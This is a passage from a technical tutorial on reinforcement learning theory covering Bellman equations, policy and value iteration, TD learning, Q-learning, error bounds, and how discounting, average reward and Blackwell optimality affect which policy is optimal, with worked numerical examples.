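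(1/T) Σₜ [expected return from step t with φ − expected return from step t without φ]

where both returns start from the history that the agent has actually reached. The agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them approaches zero.

Suppose γ is 0, so each return is just the next reward. Action a gives a reward of 1 for the first 600 steps and 0 after that, while b gives 0 for the first 600 steps and 1 after that. An agent that immediately settles on a and stops learning has an average reward of 1 at step 600. By step 10,000, its average has fallen to 0.06, while "always b" has averaged 0.94, so its regret is 0.88. An agent that starts with a and switches to b within 20 steps of the change averages at least 0.998 and has no positive regret relative to either fixed policy.

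This standard can also be too easy. If the better of two actions keeps switching, and each is better half the time, both fixed policies average 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin at every step also averages 0.5, so it has no regret relative to either policy, though an agent that tracks the switches could get close to 1. A larger set of deviations may make the standard harder to meet.

Measuring regret also has a drawback, because the agent has to estimate what reward it would have received by acting differently. Bowling and Elelimy suggest reweighting the rewards it received. If the agent takes b a tenth of the time and the deviation always takes b, each reward that follows b counts ten times. This works only if the agent sometimes takes the actions that the deviation would take, so its learning rule must keep some randomness, even if those actions usually yield less reward.

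A more serious weakness is that regret takes the agent's past as given. Suppose the agent first chooses between two doors and cannot go back. One door leads to a reward of 1 on every step and the other to a reward of 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards from the first step, the returns are 10 and 1. An agent that picks the worse door has a regret of 9 at that step and none afterwards, because no later action makes a difference. Its average regret over 1,000 steps is only 0.009, even though it made a terrible choice by the usual definition. Bowling and Elelimy defend starting from the histories an agent has reached. They argue that regret then measures how much the agent would prefer to have acted differently in the situations it faced, without requiring a guess about which other situations it might have met.

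It also means that we cannot rank agents by regret. Two agents in the same environment reach different histories, so a lower regret may only mean that an agent has put itself in a situation where little can go wrong. Bowling and Elelimy concede this and think a partial ordering may be the most we can get. They accept that benchmarks may still have to compare agents by expected discounted return.

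## How the value function turns rewards into choices

The optimal value function gives each state a number, but an agent has to choose an action. The Bellman optimality equation, which we used to prove that an optimal policy exists, connects the two:

v*(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) v*(s')]

The expression in brackets is the expected return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. This is the optimal action value q*(s, a), so v*(s) is the largest q*(s, a) in that state. Applying the same fact to the next state gives an equation that contains only q*:

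q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) maxₐ' q*(s', a')

With γ below 1, an agent that knows v* or q* can act optimally by choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state.

### Greedy with rewards, greedy with values

A greedy method picks whatever looks best now, even if that rules out something better later. In the two-loop task, an agent that is greedy with respect to immediate rewards always goes left, and its return is 5.263 when γ = 0.9.

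An agent that is greedy with respect to v* also looks only one step ahead, but it adds the discounted value of the state it will reach:

q*(top, left) = 1 + 0.9 × 8.526 = 8.674

q*(top, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 10.526 = 9.474

The agent goes right and gets the highest return any policy can achieve. The value of R already includes the reward of 2 on the way back and every reward after that, so the agent doesn't need to look further ahead. Sutton and Barto see this as the beauty of v*, since looking only one step ahead is enough to choose optimally in the long run.

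The best action depends on the immediate reward as well as the value of the next state, so it doesn't always lead to the state with the highest value. With γ = 0.4, R has an optimal value of 2.476 and L only 0.476, but left is the better action because it is worth 1 + 0.4 × 0.476 = 1.190, while right is worth 0.4 × 2.476 = 0.990.

To make this comparison with v*, the agent needs a model of the environment, meaning the expected rewards and the transition probabilities. The values of L and R alone don't show which action leads to which state. With q*, the agent needs no model and no lookahead, because it can compare 8.674 with 9.474 directly. But q* has one entry for each state and action, so the gridworld needs 100 numbers instead of 25.

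### The optimal gridworld

These are the optimal values for the gridworld with γ = 0.9:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 22.0 | 24.4 (A) | 22.0 | 19.4 (B) | 17.5 |
| Row 2 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| Row 3 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 16.0 (B') | 14.4 |
| Row 4 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| Row 5 | 14.4 | 16.0 (A') | 14.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |

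The value of A is 10/(1 − γ⁵) = 24.419, because the agent walks straight back up from A' each time. The value of most other cells is 24.419 multiplied by 0.9 once for each step to A. For example, A' is four steps away, so its value is 0.9⁴ × 24.419 = 16.0.

Rewards alone give the agent almost no guidance here. In the 23 ordinary cells, every move yields 0 unless it hits a wall, so an agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids the walls and otherwise wanders.

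From the cell directly below B, an agent following the optimal policy turns left and walks three steps to A, even though B and its reward of 5 are one step away. Going to A is worth 0.729 × 24.419 = 17.80, and going to B is worth 0.9 × 19.419 = 17.48. The agent heads for B only from the top right corner, because from there it would need five steps to get around B to A.

### Improving a policy

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the optimal values. If it knows only the values of its current policy π, it can use them to find a better policy. Let π' be another deterministic policy, and suppose that in every state

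q_π(s, π'(s)) ≥ v_π(s)

Following π' for one step and then returning to π is therefore at least as good as following π throughout. By the policy improvement theorem, following π' all the time is then also at least as good as following π, so v_π'(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every state.

To prove it, let the agent follow π' for two steps before it returns to π. Compared with following π' for one step, only the action in the second state changes, and by assumption this change can't reduce the expected return from that state. The same argument applies to a third step, a fourth and so on. After n steps we have

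E_π'[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿv_π(Sₙ)] ≥ v_π(s)

With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the last term inside the expectation goes to zero as n grows, leaving v_π'(s) on the left.

The two-loop task gives a numerical example of this. "Always left" is worth 5.263 from the top. If the agent goes right on the first visit and left on every later one, the value is 6.063. Going right on the first two visits raises it to 6.711, and on the first three to 7.236. The value keeps rising with each additional visit on which the agent goes right, approaching 9.474, the value of "always right".

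Howard's policy iteration applies the theorem repeatedly. Each round computes the current policy's value function, then switches to the greedy policy for those values. If the first policy is "always left", the value of R is 6.737, so right has an action value of 0.9 × 6.737 = 6.063 against 5.263 for left, and the policy switches to right. In the second round, the action values are 9.474 for right and 8.674 for left, so the policy stays the same and the method stops.

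When policy iteration stops, its policy is optimal because a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. It must stop eventually, since each switch gives a strictly better policy and a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. But with γ = 0.5 both loops are equally good, and a program that breaks ties at random could switch between them forever. To prevent this, the program should change an action only if another one is strictly better.

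In the gridworld, policy iteration turns random moves into an optimal policy in two improvements, if the agent keeps its current action in a tie. The first improvement sends the agent straight from A' back to A, but it also sends the agent from B' back to B every time. This raises the value of B from 5.3 to 5/(1 − 0.9³) = 18.45. Under the new values, walking from B' to A is better than returning to B, so the second improvement makes that change and raises the value of B to 19.42.

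Sutton and Barto give a larger example, a car rental firm with two locations and up to 20 cars at each. A rental earns $10, moving a car overnight costs $2, and the firm can move up to five cars a night. There are 441 states and up to 11 actions in each, so there are too many policies to list. Starting from a policy that never moves a car, policy iteration finds an optimal policy after four improvements.

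### How much a change of policy gains

When the agent switched from left to right, the new action was worth 0.8 more than the old one. We call this difference the advantage of the action:

A_π(s, a) = q_π(s, a) − v_π(s)

Under "always left", going right at the top has an advantage of 6.063 − 5.263 = 0.8. Under the fair coin, right has an advantage of 0.4 and left has −0.4. The advantages of a policy's own actions always average to zero, because the state value is the average of the action values. With γ below 1, a policy is optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage in any state.

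The advantage of 0.8 is the gain from going right once. Going right every time gains 9.474 − 5.263 = 4.211. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove a formula that connects the two figures, now known as the performance difference lemma:

v_π'(s) − v_π(s) = Σ_(x, a) d(x, a) A_π(x, a)

Here d(x, a) is the discounted number of times that an agent starting from s and following π' takes action a in state x. An agent that starts at the top and follows "always right" makes 5.263 discounted visits to the top and gains 0.8 on each. It gains nothing at R, where there is only one action. The total gain is 0.8 × 5.263 = 4.211, which equals the difference between the two values. An agent that switches to the fair coin instead gains an average of 0.4 per visit, or 2.105 in all. Adding this to the original policy's value of 5.263 gives the 7.368 we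 found before.

(Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves the lemma for ordinary values, as we use them here.)

The proof works by adding terms that cancel. Let the agent follow π' from state s, and consider the sum

Σₜ γᵗ [Rₜ₊₁ + γv_π(Sₜ₊₁) − v_π(Sₜ)]

The value of each state after the first appears twice with the same weight, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, leaving only the rewards and −v_π(s), so the expected sum is v_π'(s) − v_π(s). Given the state and action at step t, the expected value of the bracket is the advantage of that action. Adding up these advantages over the run gives the lemma.

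The policy improvement theorem follows directly, because the total can't be negative if the new policy never takes an action with a negative advantage. But the formula is difficult to apply in practice, because it adds up the old policy's advantages over the states that the new policy visits. An agent that estimates advantages from experience has good estimates mainly for states that its old policy visits, and the new policy may visit others.

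Kakade and Langford's solution is to change the policy gradually. At each step the agent follows the new policy with a small probability and the old one otherwise. It then visits nearly the same states as before, so the average advantage under the old policy estimates the gain well. They show that if this average is positive and the probability is small enough, the change will improve the expected return from the chosen distribution of starting states. A full switch based on inaccurate values is not guaranteed to improve it.

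### Value iteration

Policy iteration computes each policy's values exactly before it improves the policy, which may be unnecessary. Sutton and Barto show this with a grid of 16 cells where every move earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches one of two corners. When the agent moves at random, some cells have a value of −22. After three sweeps of iterative policy evaluation, starting from values of zero, no estimate is below −3, but acting greedily on these estimates is already optimal.

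Value iteration does away with the separate evaluation. It starts with any list of values and repeatedly replaces each one with the best result of looking one step ahead, which is the operation T from the existence proof. Here are the first sweeps for the two-loop task with γ = 0.9, starting from zero:

| Sweep | Left at the top | Right at the top | New values (top, L, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
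| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.8, 0.9, 2.9 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 | 0 + 0.9 × 2.9 = 2.61 | 2.61, 1.62, 3.62 |

On the first sweep, all the values are zero, so the agent compares only rewards and prefers left. By the second sweep, the value of R includes the reward of 2, and the greedy choice changes to right. It never changes back, because right stays ahead by 0.8 on every later sweep. The values take 66 sweeps to get within 0.01 of their limits in all three states.

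Both methods are much faster than comparing policies one by one, and Sutton and Barto report that people use them on problems with millions of states. But backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, so a single sweep at a million updates a second would take about three million years.

A program can update the values of states in any order, and they still converge when γ is below 1, as long as it never stops updating any state. It can therefore concentrate on the states that an agent visits. Sutton and Barto use the name "generalized policy iteration" for any process in which values move towards those of the current policy while the policy moves towards the greedy one. They think it describes almost all reinforcement learning methods.

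### Learning values from experience

Policy iteration and value iteration both need a model. An agent without one can average the returns it observes, but it has to wait for the end of an episode to know a return. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, updates an estimate after every step:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The step size α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets, called the TD error, is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the old estimate. By the Bellman equation, this error would average zero if the estimates were correct.

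Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a drive home. As you leave the highway, you expect to need another 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, you are stuck behind a truck and expect to need another 10. Your new estimate for the drive from the exit is therefore 20 minutes, and with α = 0.5 a TD learner immediately changes 15 to 17.5. The drive from the exit actually takes 23 minutes. A learner that waits for the outcome changes 15 to 19, but only after arriving.

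TD learning updates each estimate partly from other estimates, but for a fixed policy and a table of values, its estimates still converge to the true values with probability 1 if every state keeps recurring and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. TD learning can also make better use of limited data. Suppose we observe eight episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1 and one with 0. Six of the eight visits to B led to a reward of 1, so the obvious estimate of B's value is 0.75.

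For A, averaging returns gives 0, since the only episode from A had a return of 0. Applying TD learning to the same data repeatedly until the estimates settle gives 0.75, because A led to B and B's estimated value is 0.75. The estimate of 0 fits the past data perfectly, but if the process is Markov, 0.75 should predict future episodes better. Sutton and Barto also compared the methods on a random walk over five states, where TD learning had consistently lower errors over 100 runs. In 2018 they knew of no proof that either method is faster in general.

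### Q-learning

TD learning as described so far evaluates a policy but doesn't choose one. Watkins introduced a version that learns q* directly in his Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s', the agent changes one entry in its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ' Q(s', a')]

The bracket is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation for q*, with one observed transition in place of the average over all possible transitions. This works because the maximum in that equation is inside the average. In the equation for v* the maximum is outside, so an agent would need the average for every action before it could take the maximum.

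We can follow the first few updates in the two-loop task, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every entry starting at 0. Suppose the agent goes left once and then right twice.

| Step | Action | Reward plus discounted best next entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top, left | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | L, back | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 3 | top, right | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 4 | R, back | 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.45 | 1.225 |
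| 5 | top, right | 0 + 0.9 × 1.225 = 1.103 | 0.551 |

After five steps, the entry for right has risen above the entry for left, at 0.551 compared with 0.5. The first trip to the right did not raise the entry for right, because the entry for R was still 0. The reward of 2 then raised the entry for R, which allowed the second trip to raise the entry for right.

In step 4, the agent used 0.5, the best entry at the top, even though it then went right, which had an entry of 0. A related method called Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent takes next, so it would have used 0. If the agent always tosses a fair coin at the top, Sarsa's entries for left and right approach 6.968 and 7.768, the action values of the coin-tossing policy. Q-learning's entries approach the optimal values, 8.674 and 9.474, even though the agent is following a policy that isn't optimal.

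Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, prove that the entries converge to q* with probability 1 in a finite MDP with γ below 1, under these conditions:

- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent stores a separate entry for every state and action.
- For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

A step size of 1/i for the i-th update of an entry satisfies the last condition. The condition also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, since otherwise the step sizes couldn't add up to infinity. An agent that starts with zeros and always takes the action with the highest entry can violate this requirement. If it goes left first, the entry for left becomes 0.5 while right stays at 0, so the agent goes left forever and never finds the reward of 2.

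The requirement on the squares makes the steps shrink, so chance has less and less effect. Suppose instead that α stays at 0.5 and the right loop gives a reward of 4 or 0 at random. Each reward then contributes half its value to the new entry for R, so the entry is 2 higher after a 4 than after a 0, however long the agent has been learning.

In their proof that Q-learning converges, Watkins and Dayan imagine each experience written on a card, with the latest on top of the deck and the initial Q-learning entries on the bottom card. To take an action, a player looks down the deck for the latest card with the same state and action. With probability α, the player accepts the card, receives its reward and moves to its next state, keeping only the cards below it. Otherwise the player keeps looking further down. If the player accepts no card, they receive the initial entry and the game ends. The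 Q-learning entries equal the optimal action values of this game. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities and rewards approach those of the real environment, so the Q-learning entries approach the real environment's optimal action values.

Infinitely many tries is a demanding condition, and the theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs 3(2⁵⁰ − 51) steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, which takes more than a century at a million steps a second. The requirement for separate table entries is just as restrictive in practice, because large problems require function approximation. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge to the right values without a full table.

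### What errors in the values cost

If an agent has only approximate values, how much does it lose by acting greedily on them? Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, answer this for a finite MDP. If the estimate of v* is wrong by at most ε in every state, and the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, then the value of the greedy policy is below v* by at most

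2γε/(1 − γ)

in any state. With ε = 0.1, this is 1.8 for γ = 0.9 and 19.8 for γ = 0.99.

The factor of 2 appears because the agent compares two actions. It may overrate the states that follow one action by ε and underrate those that follow the other by ε. After discounting, the comparison is wrong by at most 2γε, so a single choice can lose at most that much value. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss is at most 2γε times the discounted number of steps, which is 1/(1 − γ). If the agent uses estimates of q* that are wrong by at most ε, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), because the agent doesn't discount the errors before comparing actions.

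The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) describe the bound as quite likely loose. That is true of most problems, but in the worst case the loss can come arbitrarily close to the bound. Let γ be 0.99. In state X, the agent can either leave for an end state and receive no further rewards, or stay in X and receive a reward of −0.197. Leaving is optimal, and both states have an optimal value of 0. Suppose the agent estimates the value of X as 0.1 and that of the end state as −0.1. It then values staying at −0.197 + 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.098 and leaving at 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.099. The agent therefore stays forever, and its discounted return is −19.7 instead of 0.

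This example requires errors in opposite directions, two nearly equal actions, and an agent that faces the same choice at every step. In most problems the loss is far smaller, because the agent uses the values only to rank actions. Adding 1,000 to every value makes ε equal to 1,000, but it raises every action's score by the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same. In the two-loop task, the first sweep of value iteration gave values of 1, 0 and 2, which are wrong by up to 8.526. The bound on the loss for an error of that size is 153, but the greedy policy for these values is already optimal.

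Errors matter only if they are large enough to change a ranking. In the two-loop task with γ = 0.9, right is better by 0.8, so the agent goes right whenever 2γε < 0.8, or ε < 0.444. If L is too high and R too low by slightly more than 0.444, the agent goes left and loses 4.211. The bound is about 8, nearly twice the true loss, because the agent has a choice only on every other step.

Mistakes also matter little in states that the agent rarely visits. Sutton and Barto mention TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played with exceptional skill. They think it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of all possible positions, but these positions hardly ever came up in games against experts.

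Searching further ahead also reduces the effect of errors. An agent that plans h steps ahead and uses its value estimates only at the end discounts the errors in those estimates by γʰ instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, planning 100 steps ahead lowers the bound from 19.8 to 7.3, although such a search often requires far too much computation. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites programs that combine learned values with tree search as evidence that looking several steps ahead can work noticeably better than looking one step ahead.

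To use the bound, we need to know ε, but computing it directly requires v*, which the agent is still trying to find. Value iteration lets us bound ε without knowing v*. If one more sweep would change no value by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). When γ is close to 1, δ must therefore be much smaller than the error we are willing to accept. With γ = 0.99, for example, δ must be at most 0.001 to guarantee that ε is at most 0.1.

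Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in value doesn't always mean the agent nearly succeeds. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal a hundred steps away. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has a value of about 0.00003 from the start. A policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much, so even very accurate value estimates may not be accurate enough for the agent to reach the goal.

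## How the discount factor changes which policy is optimal

A goal a hundred steps away is worth almost nothing when γ is 0.9, but going there is still optimal if the task has no other reward. When the agent must choose between rewards, changing γ can change which policy is optimal, so γ is then part of the task, just as the rewards are.

In the two-loop task, left is optimal when γ is below 0.5 and right when it is above 0.5. This threshold is higher when the larger reward takes longer to arrive. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which the 2 arrives after five steps. If both loops take five steps, with the 1 on the first step and the 2 on the last, right is better when 2γ⁴ > 1, so γ has to be above 0.841. If the 2 comes a hundred steps later than the 1, γ has to be above 0.993.

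As γ rises, a policy can stop being optimal and later become optimal again. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik's *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), action a gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, while action b gives rewards of 0, 6 and −8 in successive steps. The value of b is 6γ − 8γ², which is above 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Below that range, the 6 is discounted too heavily for b to be better than a. Within it, the 6 counts for enough to make b better, because the −8 is still heavily discounted. Above it, the −8 carries enough weight to make a better again. The paper proves that the better of two policies can change any number of times as γ rises, at any chosen values of γ.

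### A reachable goal that the agent never reaches

An optimal policy may never reach the goal, even when the agent is able to reach it. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot moves along a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. Each step takes the robot one position left or right, except that a move left from 0 leaves it at 0. A step from position x has a cost of x + 1, equivalent to a reward of −(x + 1). At the goal, the robot stops and incurs no further cost.

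Walking from 0 to the goal incurs a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 incurs a penalty of 1 per step forever, so without discounting its total is infinite. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total penalty is 1/(1 − γ) for staying and 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴ for walking. When γ is 0.9, these totals are 10 and 11.43, so the optimal policy is to stay at 0 forever.

To find the threshold, we can write the cost of the walk as (1 − 6γ⁵ + 5γ⁶)/(1 − γ)². Staying is then cheaper when

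6γ⁴ − 5γ⁵ < 1

which holds for γ below about 0.916. The same comparison from the other positions gives thresholds of 0.907 from 1, 0.863 from 2 and 0.586 from 3. From 4 the robot should always go to the goal, because both moves cost 5 and a move to the right ends the costs. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy therefore walks to the goal from 2, 3 and 4 but retreats from 1 to 0 and stays there.

Georgiev and colleagues prove that costs and a discount with this effect exist whenever the robot can reach its goal but can also go round in a circle. They conclude that discounting is a heuristic and that designers should minimise true costs, such as time or energy. The example depends, though, on costs that rise along the way. If every step costs 1, a path of n steps has a discounted cost of (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which is less than the cost of never arriving, so the robot heads for the goal at any γ between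 0 and 1. Because this task can end, its designer can also avoid discounting by setting γ to 1.

### Average reward

In a task that never ends, γ = 1 gives infinite totals, so we need another way to give later rewards their full weight. The average reward of a policy is its long-run reward per step:

r(π) = the limit of (1/T) E_π[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T] as T grows

In the two-loop task, the average reward per step is 0.5 for "always left", 0.75 for choosing by a fair coin flip and 1 for "always right". Average reward doesn't depend on γ, so "always right" is best by this measure for every discount factor.

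The long-run average doesn't depend on anything that happens only for a limited time. An agent that goes left for a million steps and then right forever has an average reward of 1, the same as one that goes right from the start. On Georgiev and colleagues' line, every path to the goal has an average cost of 0, even if the robot first stays at position 4 for a year.

One remedy is to send the robot back to 0 whenever it reaches the goal and give it a bonus. If the return takes one step, each round takes six steps and gives a total reward of the bonus minus 15. Staying at 0 gives a reward of −1 per step, so going to the goal has a higher average reward only if the bonus is more than 9. Georgiev and colleagues show that the bonus can also distort the choice of path, because a shorter path with larger total penalties lets the robot collect it more often. Using average reward removes γ, but here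 the designer has to choose a bonus.

Value functions still exist without a discount. Sutton and Barto subtract the average reward from each reward and call the sum the differential return:

Gₜ = (Rₜ₊₁ − r(π)) + (Rₜ₊₂ − r(π)) + …

A state's differential value is its expected differential return. The Bellman equation for differential values uses r − r(π) in place of r and has no γ. For "always right", the differential values are −0.5 at the top, 0.5 at R and −1.5 at L. The sum of differential rewards does not converge, because from the top its partial sums alternate between −1 and 0. Sutton and Barto handle such cases by discounting the terms and letting γ approach 1, which gives −0.5 for the top. The value of R is 1 higher than that of the top because an agent starting at R is one step ahead, and each step earns an average reward of 1.

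With this change, most learning methods for discounted values still work. Sutton and Barto apply one to a queue for ten servers. Customers pay 1, 2, 4 or 8 according to their priority, and each busy server becomes free with probability 0.06 per step. The agent must accept or reject the customer at the head of the queue, and accepting one who pays 1 may leave no server for one who pays 8. After two million steps, the agent estimated its average reward at about 2.31 per step.

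Average reward has technical problems of its own. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that it can jump when the policy changes slightly, which makes it hard to improve a policy by small steps. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent leaves it for a state that gives 0 forever. A policy that never leaves has an average reward of 1, but one that leaves with probability 0.0001 per step has an average reward of 0. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value falls only from 100 to 99.02. Many algorithms for average reward also assume that the environment has a structure that rules out such cases, and this can be hard to check.

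### Optimal for every γ close to 1

Blackwell's 1962 paper kept discounting but removed the dependence on any particular γ. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some threshold up to but not including 1. "Always right" is Blackwell-optimal in the two-loop task, and so is walking to the goal on the line.

Every finite MDP has such a policy. For a fixed policy, the values solve a set of linear equations, so each state's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is then either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. In the two-loop task, the difference at the top is (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²), which is zero only at γ = 0.5. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies and states, there is a last point below 1 at which any pair of policies changes order. A policy that is optimal beyond that point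 stays optimal for every larger γ below 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out that this argument also divides the range of γ into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible average reward, but the converse is false. Actions a and b from Grand-Clément and Petrik's example both have an average reward of 0, because no rewards follow the first few. As γ approaches 1, the value of b approaches −2 while that of a stays at 1, so only a is Blackwell-optimal.

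### How close to 1 is close enough

We could find a Blackwell-optimal policy with the ordinary methods for discounted tasks if we knew how high γ had to be. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the value of γ above which every policy optimal for the discounted return is also Blackwell-optimal.

The Blackwell discount factor can be higher than the discount factor from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Suppose the agent also has an action c, which gives rewards of 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. Its value is 1 at γ = 0.75, where it ties with action a, and lower everywhere else. Action a is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards, but a program that solves the task with γ = 0.75 may return c, which isn't Blackwell-optimal. The Blackwell discount factor here is therefore 0.75. According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, earlier work often overlooked this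 distinction.

They also prove an upper bound. Let n be the number of states, and suppose that every probability and reward is a fraction with denominator m, with no reward's numerator larger than r_max in absolute value. The Blackwell discount factor is then less than

1 − 1/(2N^(N/2 + 2) (L + 1)^N), where N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · r_max · m²ⁿ · 4ⁿ

The proof again uses a polynomial with integer coefficients, which is zero at every γ where two policies have equal values and also at γ = 1. Number theory gives a minimum distance between different zeros of such a polynomial, so which policy has the higher value can't change within that distance of 1.

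The bound is extremely loose. For the two-loop task, n = 3, m = 1 and r_max = 2, which gives N = 5 and L = 768. The bound is therefore 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, while the true value is 0.5. A computer that stores γ as an ordinary 64-bit number would round the bound to 1. The bound is mainly useful in theory. Linear programming can solve a discounted task in time that depends on the number of digits in γ, so the bound leads to a polynomial-time method for finding Blackwell-optimal policies in any finite MDP with rational data.

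*Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) improved the bound and extended the analysis to two-player games. It also bounded the γ needed for criteria between average reward and Blackwell optimality, such as choosing the highest differential values among policies with the highest average reward. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) tightened the bounds again by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, instead of all pairs of policies.

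No proof can show that a fixed γ such as 0.99 is high enough for every task. Allamigeon and colleagues cite tasks with random transitions in which 1/(1 − γ) has to grow in proportion to 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. For 60 states, that is a factor of about a million. A bound also needs exact information about the rewards. If the right loop paid 1.001 instead of 2, the threshold would be 0.999 instead of 0.5. An agent that learns about rewards only from experience can't rule out a difference in reward that small.

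### Averaging discounted values over the states a policy visits

We could also try to keep a modest γ and turn the discounted values into a single score. Let μ(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s under policy π. The average discounted value over the states it visits is

V̄(π) = Σ_s μ(s) v_π(s)

Sutton and Barto show that γ has no effect on how this score ranks policies. To see why, we can average both sides of the Bellman equation over the agent's time. The next reward then averages r(π). The next state is simply the state one step later, so in the long run the agent spends the same share of its time in each state, and the average value is V̄(π) again. So

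V̄(π) = r(π) + γV̄(π), which gives V̄(π) = r(π)/(1 − γ)

We can see the same thing by following a single reward through the returns. It counts in full in the return from the step just before it, γ times in the return from the step before that, then γ² times, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every reward, so the average return is the average reward times this constant. Naik and colleagues note that this works for any weights that depend only on delay and have a finite sum.

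With γ = 0.3, left is the optimal choice in the two-loop task, but the average score ranks right higher:

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Value of top | 1.099 | 0.659 |
| Value of L | 0.330 | 0.198 |
| Value of R | 2.330 | 2.198 |
| Average over the states visited | 0.714 | 1.429 |

"Always left" has a higher value than "always right" from each of the three states, but its average value is only half as large because the two averages weight the states differently. "Always left" spends half its time at L, where the next reward is 0, while "always right" spends half its time at R, where the next reward is 2. If we use the same weights for both policies, left has the higher average. For example, with half the weight on the top state and half on R, left averages 1.714 and right averages 1.429.

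Under the state-by-state definition, an optimal policy does what is best from the agent's current state, and from the top state, a reward of 2 that comes one step later is worth only 0.6. The average over visited states also depends on which states the policy leads to. Sutton and Barto conclude that discounting has no role in defining the problem when the agent uses function approximation. γ then becomes a parameter of the solution method.

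### The case against discounting

Naik and colleagues, who include Sutton, make this identity part of a broader argument:

1. Many important tasks are continuing. An agent that routes internet packets or controls the temperature of a data centre has one long life and no fresh starts.
2. In a large task the agent can represent only some policies, and the optimal policy is usually not one of them. The agent should therefore look for the best policy it can represent.
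3. The discounted definition compares policies state by state, which leaves some pairs of policies without a ranking.
4. Among the policies the agent can represent, there is usually none that is at least as good as all the others from every state.

"The best policy the agent can represent" therefore usually has no meaning under the discounted definition. "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem" takes its title from this problem and recommends average reward instead, which gives each policy a single number.

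The conclusion follows from the premises, although "usually" in the last premise is a judgement based on earlier examples, not a theorem. But the problem can also arise without discounting. When an agent couldn't tell state X from state Y, there was no best policy even though γ made no difference, because each episode ended after one action. Episodic tasks avoid the problem because they have a distribution of starting states. Average reward avoids it when every starting state leads to the same average. If the agent starts behind one of two doors, with different rewards and no way back, the average depends on the door, and it may again be impossible to rank some policies.

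The argument does establish that an agent with a restricted set of policies needs some rule for weighing one state against another. Sutton and Barto admit that function approximation removes the guarantee of policy improvement in episodic and average-reward tasks as well as discounted ones, so changing the objective doesn't restore it.

### Ways to keep the discount

The easiest way to rank policies is to score each one by its expected discounted return from a distribution of starting states. Naik and colleagues object that this puts too much weight on the start of the agent's life, since the agent may never see its starting states again.

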